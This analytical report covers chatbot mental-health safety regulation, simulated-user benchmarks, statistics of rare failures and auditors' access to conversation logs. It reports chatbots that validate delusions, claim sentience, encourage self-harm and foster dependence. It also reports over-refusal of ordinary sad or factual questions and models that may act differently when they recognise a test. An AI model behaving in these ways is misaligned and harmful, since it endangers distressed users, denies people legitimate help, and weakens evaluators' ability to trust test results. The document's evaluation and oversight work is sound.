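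Opponents of Colorado's HB 26-1263 blamed industry lobbyists for the bill's exemption thresholds. In Slow Tech Revolution's *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*, a campaigner who testified against the bill calls it "worse than doing nothing". The group campaigns against such bills and its account is one-sided, but it has reason to worry that parents may relax once a law has passed, without noticing that it exempts the app on their child's phone.

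Google's proposals focus more on a chatbot's behaviour than on its category. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes a federal law that would require disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, ban gamified rewards, and require a "pause-and-direct" procedure for questions about self-harm. These rules could apply to a general assistant as easily as to a companion. But they appear under the heading of protecting minors, although a bipolar adult needs the self-harm procedure just as much.

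Companies have reasonable grounds for wanting exemptions. A chatbot that tracks parcels doesn't need a policy on romantic role play, and fixed costs burden small firms most. Stricter age rules would also push companies to collect more personal data from all users, including adults. These reasons justify exempting narrow tools, but they are much weaker for a chatbot that will talk about anything, however its maker describes it.

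The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law from the privacy group EPIC, treats chatbots as products, like a phone charger that might start a fire, and is meant to protect all their users. This is the opposite of the approach taken in most exemptions.

### Triggers between claims and use

California's test of capability is a compromise between judging a chatbot by its maker's claims and judging it by how people use it. The test covers products that make no emotional claims, and nobody has to read users' messages to apply it. A company can avoid regulation by removing capabilities, which is sometimes what the legislature wants. For instance, SB 243 exempts a video game character if it can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex. The danger is that a company keeps the capabilities and disputes whether the definition covers its product. It might delete the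 word "friend" from its website, call the chatbot's memory a productivity feature and wait for someone to sue.

Another option is to attach duties to the conversation instead of the product. Any chatbot capable of open-ended conversation would need a tested way to respond when someone mentions suicide, and only companies that claim to treat an illness would have to prove that the treatment works. The study helper, the companion and the depression treatment would face the same check on the 16-year-old's message, so a company could not avoid that check by relabelling its product. A company might instead make its chatbot refuse every sad conversation, so an auditor would have to penalize needless refusals as well as dangerous replies.

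A law could base audits on use rather than on makers' claims, for example by requiring an outside audit once 1% of a chatbot's conversations showed signs of a crisis. But a percentage can miss the chatbots with the most people at risk. A companion app with 200,000 users, 2% of them in crisis, has 4,000 people at risk and would need an audit, while a general assistant with 100 million users, 0.1% of them in crisis, has 100,000 and would not. The assistant's maker could also lower its percentage by attracting more users who aren't in crisis. A threshold based on the number of people at risk would avoid this but exempt small apps where nearly everyone is struggling, so a sensible law would use both thresholds.

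The measurement itself is a bigger problem. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations involve a real crisis, and the company's detector catches 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary conversations, it adds 9,990 false alarms, and the measured share is about 1.1%. If the company cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1%, the share falls to about 0.2%, far below the threshold, even though the number of real crises hasn't changed. A less honest company could also lower the share by making the detector miss more real crises or by switching it off. The Hawaii bill has a similar flaw, because a company that never learns its users' ages can be held responsible for less.

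Regulators could avoid relying on the company's detector by surveying the public. Pew already asks which chatbots people use and what they use them for. A survey that asked what people use each chatbot for would show which products they turn to for support. That would work for ChatGPT but not for small apps. Pew asked 2,555 people about Character.AI, and the 3% who use it amount to fewer than 80 people. A survey of that size would find only two or three users of an app used by one adult in a thousand.

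Fathom's *The Governance Gap in Companion Chatbots* proposes instead that the state set outcomes, such as no measurable rise in users' emotional dependency, and let licensed private bodies work out how to test for them. Fathom, which promotes such bodies, admits that there is no agreed measure of dependency yet, but hopes a legal target would create pressure to develop one. It may, but until then a company could choose whichever measure made its product look harmless.

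The simplest remedy for missing numbers would be for the law to treat any large open-ended chatbot as over the threshold until its maker showed otherwise. A company that stopped measuring would then get an audit instead of an exemption. Companies could still benefit from measuring badly, so an outsider would have to run the detector on a sample of real conversations and count what it missed.

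## Can tests with simulated users show what happens to real ones?

Few outsiders can read real chatbot conversations, so most testers use simulated users and have an AI judge score the replies. These tests are quick and cheap and put no patient at risk. It is much less clear whether a chatbot that scores well is safer for real people.

### From a profile to a score

Weilnhammer and colleagues call their framework SIM-VAIL. Each test starts from a profile, such as mania combined with a wish for permission to do something risky. Three psychiatrists on the team developed the profiles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays the user and tries to steer the chatbot towards a mistake. The simulated user may not ask outright for instructions on self-harm, violence or crime, so that any failure comes from the chatbot rather than from a forbidden request.

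The two then talk for up to ten turns, each a message and a reply. The conversation ends early if the simulated user decides the chatbot has clearly failed. The team ran each of the 30 profiles three times on each of the nine chatbots.

An AI judge then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on a long list of scales. Thirteen of the scales concern mental health, including whether the chatbot confirmed a harmful belief, invited dependence or played down a symptom. On the main scale, "concerning behavior", 1 means none and 10 means clearly harmful. Finally, clinicians rate some of the same material to check whether the judge agrees with them.

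### Which chatbots did worst

xAI's Grok 4 had the worst average score for concerning behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best, at 1.02, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came second at 3.02. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except at xAI. Simulated users with psychosis or mania drew the most concerning replies, and those with obsessive-compulsive disorder drew the fewest.

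Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, but it had an advantage because it also played the users and a sister model was the judge. The team tested it again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9 (lower is better), which was still better than any other chatbot's score in the original test. In a separate check, judges gave replies from their own model lower concern scores than other judges did, so a model should not grade itself.

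For the comparison with clinicians, 27 doctors in Britain and the United States rated 375 single exchanges. The correlation between a doctor's ratings and the judge's was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The correlation between two doctors who rated the same exchange was slightly lower, at 0.41. The judge therefore matched a doctor about as well as a second doctor did, but this is weak support for the judge because the doctors agreed so little with each other. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. The doctors also saw only one message and one reply at a time, although the harm that the framework is meant to detect builds up over a conversation.

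Agreement was closer for whole conversations, at 0.73 on a related measure, but the only human who rated those was the study's lead author, a psychiatrist who had helped write the profiles.

That author is also a paid consultant to Microsoft AI, and the senior author works for Microsoft and owns its stock. Microsoft paid for the doctors' ratings, while a grant from Britain's AI Security Institute paid for the simulations. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, was not among the nine chatbots. It would be worth having a team without a competing product repeat the work, which is possible because the test code is public.

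The nine models in the ranking were Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Llama 3.1. The same companies have since released successors to all of them, so the ranking is evidence that chatbots can differ enormously, but it is no guide to which one is safest today.

### How far judges and clinicians agree

VERA-MH, a benchmark from the mental health company Spring Health, covers only suicide risk and asks its judge much narrower questions. The judge works through up to 35 of them, mostly answered yes or no, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The answers determine a rating on five dimensions:

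- noticing possible risk
- asking about it
- guiding the user to human care
- keeping the conversation supportive
- respecting the limits of an AI.

On each, the chatbot's behaviour counts as best practice, suboptimal or potentially very harmful.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked an early version against the ratings of six clinicians. The researchers simulated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and three clinicians rated each one. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between the main AI judge and the clinicians' majority view was 0.81.

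Those are good figures, but the four AI judges that the team tried caught only 77% to 85% of the behaviour that clinicians considered potentially very harmful, which is the most important kind to catch. The clinicians also disagreed with each other, most commonly when one saw best practice and the other saw high potential for harm.

All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the scoring rules. All ten authors were also employees with equity in the company. Psychiatrists whose approaches differ more may agree far less. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.4 that researchers usually want as a minimum, and were lowest on suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that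 they disagreed because they put different weight on safety, keeping the person engaged, and culture, not because they were careless.

VERA-MH's much higher agreement shows that trained people can apply its rules consistently, but not that the rules are right. If a psychiatrist thinks that giving a hotline number immediately can make a despairing person feel dismissed, a judge that reliably rewards hotline numbers will reward what that psychiatrist considers a mistake.

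Evidence on AI judges for other conditions is more limited. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) found an AI judge potentially viable for assessing replies to people with symptoms of psychosis, but it compared the judge with human raters who were not specialists.

VERA-MH has also changed since its validation. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe a version with 100 profiles instead of ten, two conversations per profile and up to 30 turns in each. They ran it on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4, and newer models have since come out. The researchers warn that a company could tune its model to the published profiles or report only its best results.

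### How many clean tests are enough

If a chatbot fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* conversations without a failure. That rate is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Independent conversations without a failure | Failure rates they exclude, with 95% confidence |
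|---|---|
| 90 | Above about 3.3% |
| 600 | Above 0.5% |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |

A failure rate of 3.3% would be disastrous for a popular product. Bentley and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT. If each had one such conversation and 3.3% of them went badly, there would be about 40,000 failures a week. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, there would be 120. A tester who sees no failures in 90 conversations can't tell these two rates apart.

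The rule of three also makes most real tests look more conclusive than they are, because it assumes that the judge notices every failure. If the judge catches only 77% of failures, 90 conversations with no detected failures rule out only failure rates above about 4.3%.

The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent. SIM-VAIL runs each profile three times, and the scores from those repeats had a correlation of 0.75. If one chatbot's failures were that strongly correlated, 90 conversations would provide only about as much information as 36 independent ones, and finding no failures would rule out only failure rates above 8%. The loss of information is probably smaller, since part of that correlation comes from differences between the nine chatbots.

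Cost is a smaller obstacle to finding rare failures than the limited range of simulated users. Belli and colleagues put the cost of testing one company's model at about $220, or roughly $1.10 for each of the 200 conversations they recommend. At that rate, 30,000 conversations would cost $33,000, a small expense for OpenAI. But with 100 profiles, each simulated user would have 300 conversations with the chatbot, and the last of those would add very little information. The tester would learn precisely how the chatbot treats those 100 characters, but could miss a rare failure that depends on a kind of person nobody thought to invent.

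### Weeks of conversation and memory

Many people use a chatbot for weeks, but SIM-VAIL's conversations stop after ten turns. VERA-MH's stop after 30, and each begins with no memory of the last. SIM-VAIL and Chu and colleagues' study both found that chatbots' behaviour deteriorated over time, so short tests could easily miss the worst behaviour.

To find out how a chatbot treats someone in the sixth week of use, a tester first has to create five weeks of history. Each history counts as a single observation, because the chatbot's later behavior depends on what it remembers from earlier conversations. If one history takes 30 conversations, 30,000 independent histories take 900,000. At VERA-MH's price, that is about $1 million, and probably more, since providers charge for having the model reread long histories.

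A tester could save money by loading a ready-made set of memories into the chatbot, but then an AI would have written the simulated user's history as well as their current messages. If the test ran at the pace of real life instead, the company might update the chatbot before the test ended.

Small risks also add up over long use. Suppose a chatbot fails in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and someone has one conversation with it a day. If the failures are independent, that person has about a 3.6% chance of experiencing at least one within a year.

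### Testing a model and testing a product

Weilnhammer et al. and Belli et al. both reached the chatbots through developer interfaces, which companies offer to people who build software on their models. These interfaces give testers the model without most of the product around it. A consumer app may add standing instructions, memory, filters, crisis banners and staff who step in.

A score can be too harsh or too lenient when the test leaves out parts of the product. VERA-MH is designed to score only the text of the reply, so the school app Alongside would get no credit for the staff member who phones a guardian. In the other direction, a company can build a companion on a model that scores well, give it a memory and tell it to act jealous when the user leaves. The model's score would then be very weak evidence of how the companion behaves. Common Sense Media avoided the problem by testing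 through ordinary accounts, which is slower and harder to automate.

Ash, Slingshot AI's therapy app, is a rare case with published results for both the model alone and the full product. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, a paper they have since updated, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the model three times on each of SIM-VAIL's 30 profiles, without Ash's usual instructions, memory, safeguards or crisis routing. Before comparing Ash with the nine chatbots with published scores, they checked their setup by retesting GPT-5 and got scores mostly similar to the original ones.

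| Concerning behaviour, from 1 (none) to 10 | Ash | Median of the nine chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.39 | 4.48 |
| Judge: GPT-5.2 | 2.47 | 5.47 |

Both judges rated Ash far above the median general assistant and about level with the best one, Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they disagreed about how bad the median assistant was. If a regulator set the pass mark at 5, it would pass with one judge and fail with the other. Judges may be good enough to rank products, but a legal threshold would also have to specify which judge to use.

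In this study, Slingshot tested its own product with someone else's method. Three of the five authors are current or former employees, including Thomas Hull, who defended wellness chatbots at the FDA's 2025 meeting. Another author, Patricia Areán, who proposed licensing chatbots at that meeting, holds advisor shares in the company, and the fifth has a research grant from it.

### What 20,000 real conversations added

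Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, examined 20,000 conversations that Ash users had agreed to share for research, half from September 2025 and half from December. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, which partly funded the study.

An AI judge screened each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury and flagged 800. In 456 of these, Ash's separate safety software had detected a risk, which triggers a banner with crisis resources. Psychologists read the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. In the remaining three, all about self-injury, the user got no crisis resources from either the banner or the chatbot.

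The paper reports this as a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%. But the psychologists found that 264 of the 800 conversations weren't about suicide or self-injury. Without those, the rate is 3 in 536, or 0.56%, which is still low.

The judge could have missed some conversations entirely, so clinicians also read 600 chosen at random. They found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, Stamatis and colleagues conclude that Ash fails in at most 0.5% of all conversations. That is correct, but almost none of those conversations called for crisis resources. For people who do mention suicide or self-injury, six successes in six attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. The 77 referrals in 80 harder cases are better evidence that the real rate is much lower.

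The same paper reports a test in which Ash's model gave potentially harmful content in 6.2% of its replies, while six general-purpose models did so in 17% to 52%. It is tempting to compare this 6.2% with the 0.38% and conclude that artificial tests exaggerate the danger sixteenfold. However, the two figures measure different things:

| | Test | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wrote | 30 fixed messages on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, each sent 100 times | Whatever they wanted |
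| What Ash consisted of | The model alone | The whole product |
| What counted as failure | Potentially harmful content | No crisis resources after a mention of suicide or self-injury |
| Failure rate | 6.2% | 0.38% |

For self-harm alone, the failure rate in the simulated tests was 0.4%, almost identical to the rate in real conversations. This match is no more meaningful than the earlier gap, because the two rates still rely on different definitions of failure. SIM-VAIL reported average scores for Ash but no failure rate. The Ash studies therefore provide no like-for-like comparison of simulated and real failure rates.

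Tests with simulated users do show why it matters to test the whole product. The safety software missed 80 conversations, but the model responded safely in 77 of them, so testing either part alone would have been misleading.

The real conversations also show the limits of the audit's definition of failure. One of the three users who got no referral wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away after talking to Ash. Someone else may receive a hotline number and still come to harm, which the audit would count as a success. People who volunteer their conversations may also differ from those who don't, perhaps because they trust the app more.

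Tests of Ash have given conflicting results on whether it avoids difficult subjects. On four low-risk factual questions, such as which US state has the highest suicide rate, Ash answered directly about 5% of the time, while GPT-5 always did. But in SIM-VAIL, both judges gave Ash the best possible score for not refusing unnecessarily. A company could make the same chatbot look evasive or ideally open by publishing only one of these results.

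### How real the simulated users are

The 27 doctors who checked SIM-VAIL rated the realism of its simulated users at 4.15 out of 5 on average. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians were less convinced, finding the users' problems mostly realistic but their writing only somewhat so, and complaining that they repeated themselves. The simulated users also had trouble being guarded. The researchers told each one how openly to talk about suicide, but the clinicians' ratings of openness matched those instructions only 36.5% of the time. People who only hint at suicidal thoughts are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise, so a benchmark needs simulated users that can hint reliably.

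Studies of ordinary tasks suggest that AI models are too polite and positive to imitate people well. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users wrote "please", "thank you" or an apology in 39% of their messages, while real people did so in 20%. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators gave more uniformly positive feedback and that more capable models weren't necessarily more realistic. Neither study concerned mental health, but *PSI-Bench* (2026) also found differences between simulated and real patients with depression.

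If simulated users are too polite, a safety test could understate or overstate the risk. Someone who thanks a chatbot for the hotline number may be easier to redirect than someone who swears at it. But the chatbot may also be more likely to agree with a user who is always pleasant.

Real users can also behave in ways that simulated profiles don't anticipate. One Ash user invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and the strength of the urge, and later wrote only in that code. The safety software missed the symbols, but the model had their meanings in memory and offered crisis resources. A test without memory could not have included that exchange.

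Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, although Weilnhammer and colleagues found no sign of this in their transcripts.

### The testers' reply

Testers mostly accept these limits. Weilnhammer and colleagues designed SIM-VAIL to compare chatbots, not to predict what will happen to a particular person. Bentley and colleagues warn against treating VERA-MH as a comprehensive certificate. They argue that simulation can find common failures before release, when there are no real conversations to study and it would be unethical to test an unproven chatbot on suicidal people.

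Tests with simulated users are good at finding common failures. If a chatbot goes wrong in 5% of conversations, 90 independent tests have a 99% chance of producing at least one failure. In half of the 90 conversations run with VERA-MH's early version, the judge concluded that the chatbot had failed to ask properly whether the user was suicidal or safe. A company doesn't need 30,000 conversations to discover a fault that common, and VERA-MH's short questions show developers where the conversation went wrong.

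Simulation also allows experiments that nobody could run on patients. In hundreds of conversations, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were also less concerning for at least five turns. The average improvement was modest, about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, but it suggests that catching a concerning reply early is worthwhile.

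It is plausible, but less certain, that simulation can compare products. Every chatbot faces the same simulated users, so some of the test's faults should affect them all equally. The gap between Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also too large to be explained by an overly strict judge. But chatbots with similar scores could easily rank differently once their memories, filters and crisis banners were switched on. To find out, someone would have to run the same simulated users through several finished products, then have clinicians look for the same failures in random samples of each product's real conversations. If the products ranked in roughly the same order in both, a parent or regulator would have good reason to trust the cheaper simulated test.

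## Which records can an auditor obtain?

An auditor needs a random sample of real conversations to check a simulated test against reality, and the company that runs the chatbot holds those conversations. Outsiders can get other evidence more easily, but it usually reveals less about people in distress.

| Evidence, easiest first | Who can get it today | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
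| The public product | Anyone with an account | How the finished product treats a tester | How often real users meet the same failure |
| Developer access | Anyone who pays and accepts the company's terms | How the model behaves in thousands of test conversations | The effect of the app's own memory, filters and staff |
| Chats donated by users | Researchers whom users trust | What real people and chatbots wrote over months | How common the problems are |
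| Figures the company publishes | Anyone, if the company chooses to publish | The company's estimate of how many users are in distress | Whether the estimate is right |
| Internal test results | Plaintiffs through discovery, the FTC through 6(b) orders, and auditors under Adam's Law once audits begin | What the company tested and knew | What happened to users |
| Samples of conversation logs | The company, partners it chooses, and sometimes courts and regulators | Failure rates in real use | Whether anyone came to harm afterwards |
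| Use linked to later outcomes | A few researchers with users' consent | Whether users got better or worse | Whether the chatbot was the cause, unless there is a good comparison group |

Published figures rank below donated chats because an outsider can read them but usually can't make the company produce the ones that matter.

### Chats that users donate

Researchers can collect donated chats without the company's permission. The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) relied on this right in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. They paid 300 people $5 each to download and share their ChatGPT histories, which spanned about two years on average, and $2 each for a survey. Half the participants lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally doesn't apply, so people there can evidently download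 their histories too.

The 300 histories contain 138,000 conversations. The share in which people followed at least one suggestion from the chatbot about where to take the conversation rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Simulated users couldn't have revealed that, because it concerns how real people behave. But participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to qualify, and only four were 65 or older. The team won't share the data and will delete it within three years of finishing the project. This protects the donors but prevents anyone else from rechecking the results.

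The right to a copy of the records belongs to the user, and the GDPR doesn't cover people who have died. A dead user's family may need the user's password or a lawsuit to get the records.

### Studies of people who were harmed

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* is the analysis of 19 people's chats that JCOTS described. The researchers found participants by advertising for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, through the Human Line Project, a support group for such people, and through journalists. An AI model labelled all 391,562 messages using 28 categories, such as whether the chatbot claimed to be sentient, which it did in 21.2% of its messages. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average.

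Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. The chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9% of suicidal messages. For violent thoughts, the paper gives two rates of encouragement, 33.3% and 17%. The lower one is probably an error, since the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases.

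The researchers excluded logs that showed no signs of delusions, so all 19 people in the sample showed them. People who never realised anything was wrong, or were too ill to volunteer, are also missing. About four in five of the chats were with GPT-4o.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 18 people's chats from the same collection. Each model wrote its own reply to every user message in excerpts of up to 20 messages. GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions, claimed sentience or did something similar in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 86.2% for the original chatbots. This comparison overstates the progress because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, its rate was 50.3%, a fairer baseline.

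Long histories also mattered in the test. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages before an excerpt, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a suicidal message rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

People who won't share their chats may still describe what happened. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 written accounts, about half of them from relatives, partners and friends. Clinicians found delusions in 102 of the accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Four accounts described a death by suicide. Nobody verified the accounts, and they differed greatly depending on who wrote them. For example, the share mentioning isolation differed by 54 percentage points between users' accounts and other people's.

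These accounts also came through the Human Line Project. The three studies rely heavily on one support group, and two of them use the same chats, so they shouldn't count as three independent confirmations.

### OpenAI's figures on distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025), OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health emergency or an unhealthy attachment.

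| Sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including less explicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Bentley and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 million people a week, which comes from the first figure. With the same number of users, about 560,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so the three percentages can't be added together.

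OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and used a system to flag matching conversations in real traffic. It warns that these conversations are so rare that small changes in method can greatly change the result. A system that catches a useful share of them will also flag some conversations wrongly.

OpenAI's announcement gives neither the system's error rates nor a sample of conversations that outsiders could label. Nobody outside the company could tell if the true share of suicidal users were 0.05% or 0.5%. OpenAI had little obvious reason to invent such alarming numbers, but its estimates could be far off even if they were honest.

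OpenAI's claims of improvement are even harder to check. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use, but it doesn't give the rate itself. A fall from 2% to 0.7% would fit that estimate, but so would a fall from 20% to 7%, which would leave the product dangerous.

OpenAI published scores from its internal tests, in which the updated model complied with the company's rules on suicide and self-harm 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its newer mental health tests around cases its models got wrong, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

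OpenAI called the estimates an initial analysis and set no date for repeating them. Bentley and colleagues were still relying on the suicide figure in 2026. OpenAI says later measurements may not be directly comparable, so an update might not show whether things had improved.

### The most useful logs are the most private

An auditor who wants to know how a chatbot treats suicidal people has to read what they wrote. Finding those messages by random sampling would also expose many other people's messages. At OpenAI's rate of 0.05%, the auditor would have to search about 200,000 messages to find 100 with signs of suicidal thoughts. The auditor could read only the conversations that the company's detector flagged, but would then miss any that it failed to flag. The Ash study dealt with this by combining flagged conversations with a smaller random sample.

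Even with names removed, a long history can identify someone by their job, their divorce and the town where they grew up. Moore and colleagues used software to replace identifying details, and then eight people checked the excerpts by hand. They concluded that they couldn't do this reliably for longer histories, so they released only the short excerpts. But the models failed more often when they saw longer histories, so the researchers couldn't safely share the most informative data.

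There are several ways to let outsiders check logs without publishing them.

**Consented samples** are the simplest records to obtain. Ash's users can agree during sign-up to let researchers use their de-identified data. But people can't know when they sign up what they will later write in a crisis, and those who refuse may differ from those who agree. Consent is especially awkward for teenagers because a parent would normally have to give it, and McBain and colleagues found that most young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody.

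**Review on company premises** stops copies from leaving the building. The auditor can read whole conversations and notice problems that the scoring rules don't cover. But a stranger still reads the user's secrets, and the company can watch which records the auditor opens. If the company also restricts note-taking, as Adam's Law allows for documents, the auditor may struggle to support a disputed finding.

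**Automated scoring without export** exposes far less. The auditor supplies a scoring program, and the company runs it on its own servers and releases only the totals. This could cover millions of conversations, but the program will make mistakes. In the study of 19 people's chats, more than a third of the messages flagged as violent were false alarms, so clinicians would still need to read a sample.

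The company could also leave out embarrassing conversations before running the program. An auditor could check for this by holding test conversations through ordinary accounts months earlier and looking for them in the logs. If the company deleted 10% of crisis conversations at random, the chance that 50 test crisis conversations would all remain is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The check fails if the company recognises the test accounts and keeps their conversations.

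**An independent data trustee** would hold the logs, or control access to them, and decide who could use them and for what purpose. The Human Line Project already does something similar on a small scale. It removed identifiers before passing on chats and accounts, and its agreement with Morrin and colleagues limited use of the accounts to one non-commercial academic study. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* proposes that companies send anonymised reports of harm to secure repositories, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. A trustee would need a legal right to demand records, or it would receive only what companies chose to send. It would also be an attractive target for hackers.

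Researchers can sometimes avoid showing real crises to anyone. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) built simulated users from donated chat histories and added invented crises to their conversations. This gave the simulated users realistic pasts without putting any participant through an experimental emergency. But the paper warns that histories can still identify people after names are removed, and that releasing the simulated users also requires care.

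The best arrangement available now is probably to score all the logs automatically and have clinicians on company premises read some flagged conversations and some random ones. This would measure how often the chatbot fails, including failures the automated scoring misses, while exposing relatively few people's conversations to human readers. It wouldn't show what happened to users afterwards.

### Linking conversations to later health

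*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) uses histories collected from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada who had also filled in a depression questionnaire. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms had more conversations about mental health (5.7% of the total, against 3.1% for the others) and sought support more often. ChatGPT suggested professional help at nearly the same rate in both groups' health-related conversations.

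The study can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone more or less depressed. Participants answered the questionnaire once, about the previous two weeks, but many of their chats were much older.

The researchers also tried to identify participants with depressive symptoms from their language alone. Of those the best model flagged, 34% had at least moderate symptoms, compared with 25% of all participants, and the model missed about half of the people with such symptoms. An auditor who has only a company's logs would therefore struggle to find out how the chatbot treats depressed users, because what users write doesn't reliably show which of them are depressed.

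A therapy app can survey its users. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) followed people who started using Ash between January and June 2026. Every two weeks, the app offered them a short questionnaire about how well they were functioning and about grandiosity, which can be a sign of mania. The study included only people who completed the questionnaire both at the start and in week four, so it probably missed people who felt worse and deleted the app or who went into hospital.

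Hospital and death records would fill that gap, but researchers need to know who a user is to find the right record. Removing names from the logs protects users but also prevents this matching. A trustee could match the records and give researchers only the combined data, without names. Users would still have to trust the trustee with their chats and medical history.

### Europe's data access for researchers

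California lawmakers removed researchers' access from Adam's Law before it passed, but the EU provides a version of that access. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers obtain data from very large online platforms and search engines. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became the first chatbot to be designated, as a search engine. Its extra duties start in January 2027, so researchers haven't yet been able to use Article 40 to get data from OpenAI.

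The act offers two kinds of access. Article 40(12) covers data that is publicly accessible on the service, which helps with studying social network posts but reveals very little about private conversations. Article 40(4) goes further by letting researchers apply to a national regulator, which vets them and can then require the company to supply data for research on systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, include risks to minors and to mental well-being among these systemic risks.

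Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can protect the data. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger trade secrets or the security of the service. A commercial auditing firm wouldn't qualify, but the act separately requires companies to give the relevant data to the outside auditors they hire.

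It is unclear whether any of this covers ordinary chats. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and much of what people write to it involves no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages. They argue that the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators disagree, the law may not cover the conversations a team would need to study replies to suicidal users.

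Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports the Commission's view that the act could also cover an AI model built into a service that is already designated, and mentions Grok, which is part of a social network. A specialist companion app with a few million users is far below the threshold, no matter how isolated they are.

### Assessors inside the companies

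In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company was giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. Six METR staff got company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its assessments, though Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings.

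This is much better access than METR had before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could also have blocked the review entirely, although it removed nothing.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Transluce has published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, unpaid, with access to a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests for access OpenAI refused. The full report goes to a safety committee of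 the OpenAI Foundation's board.

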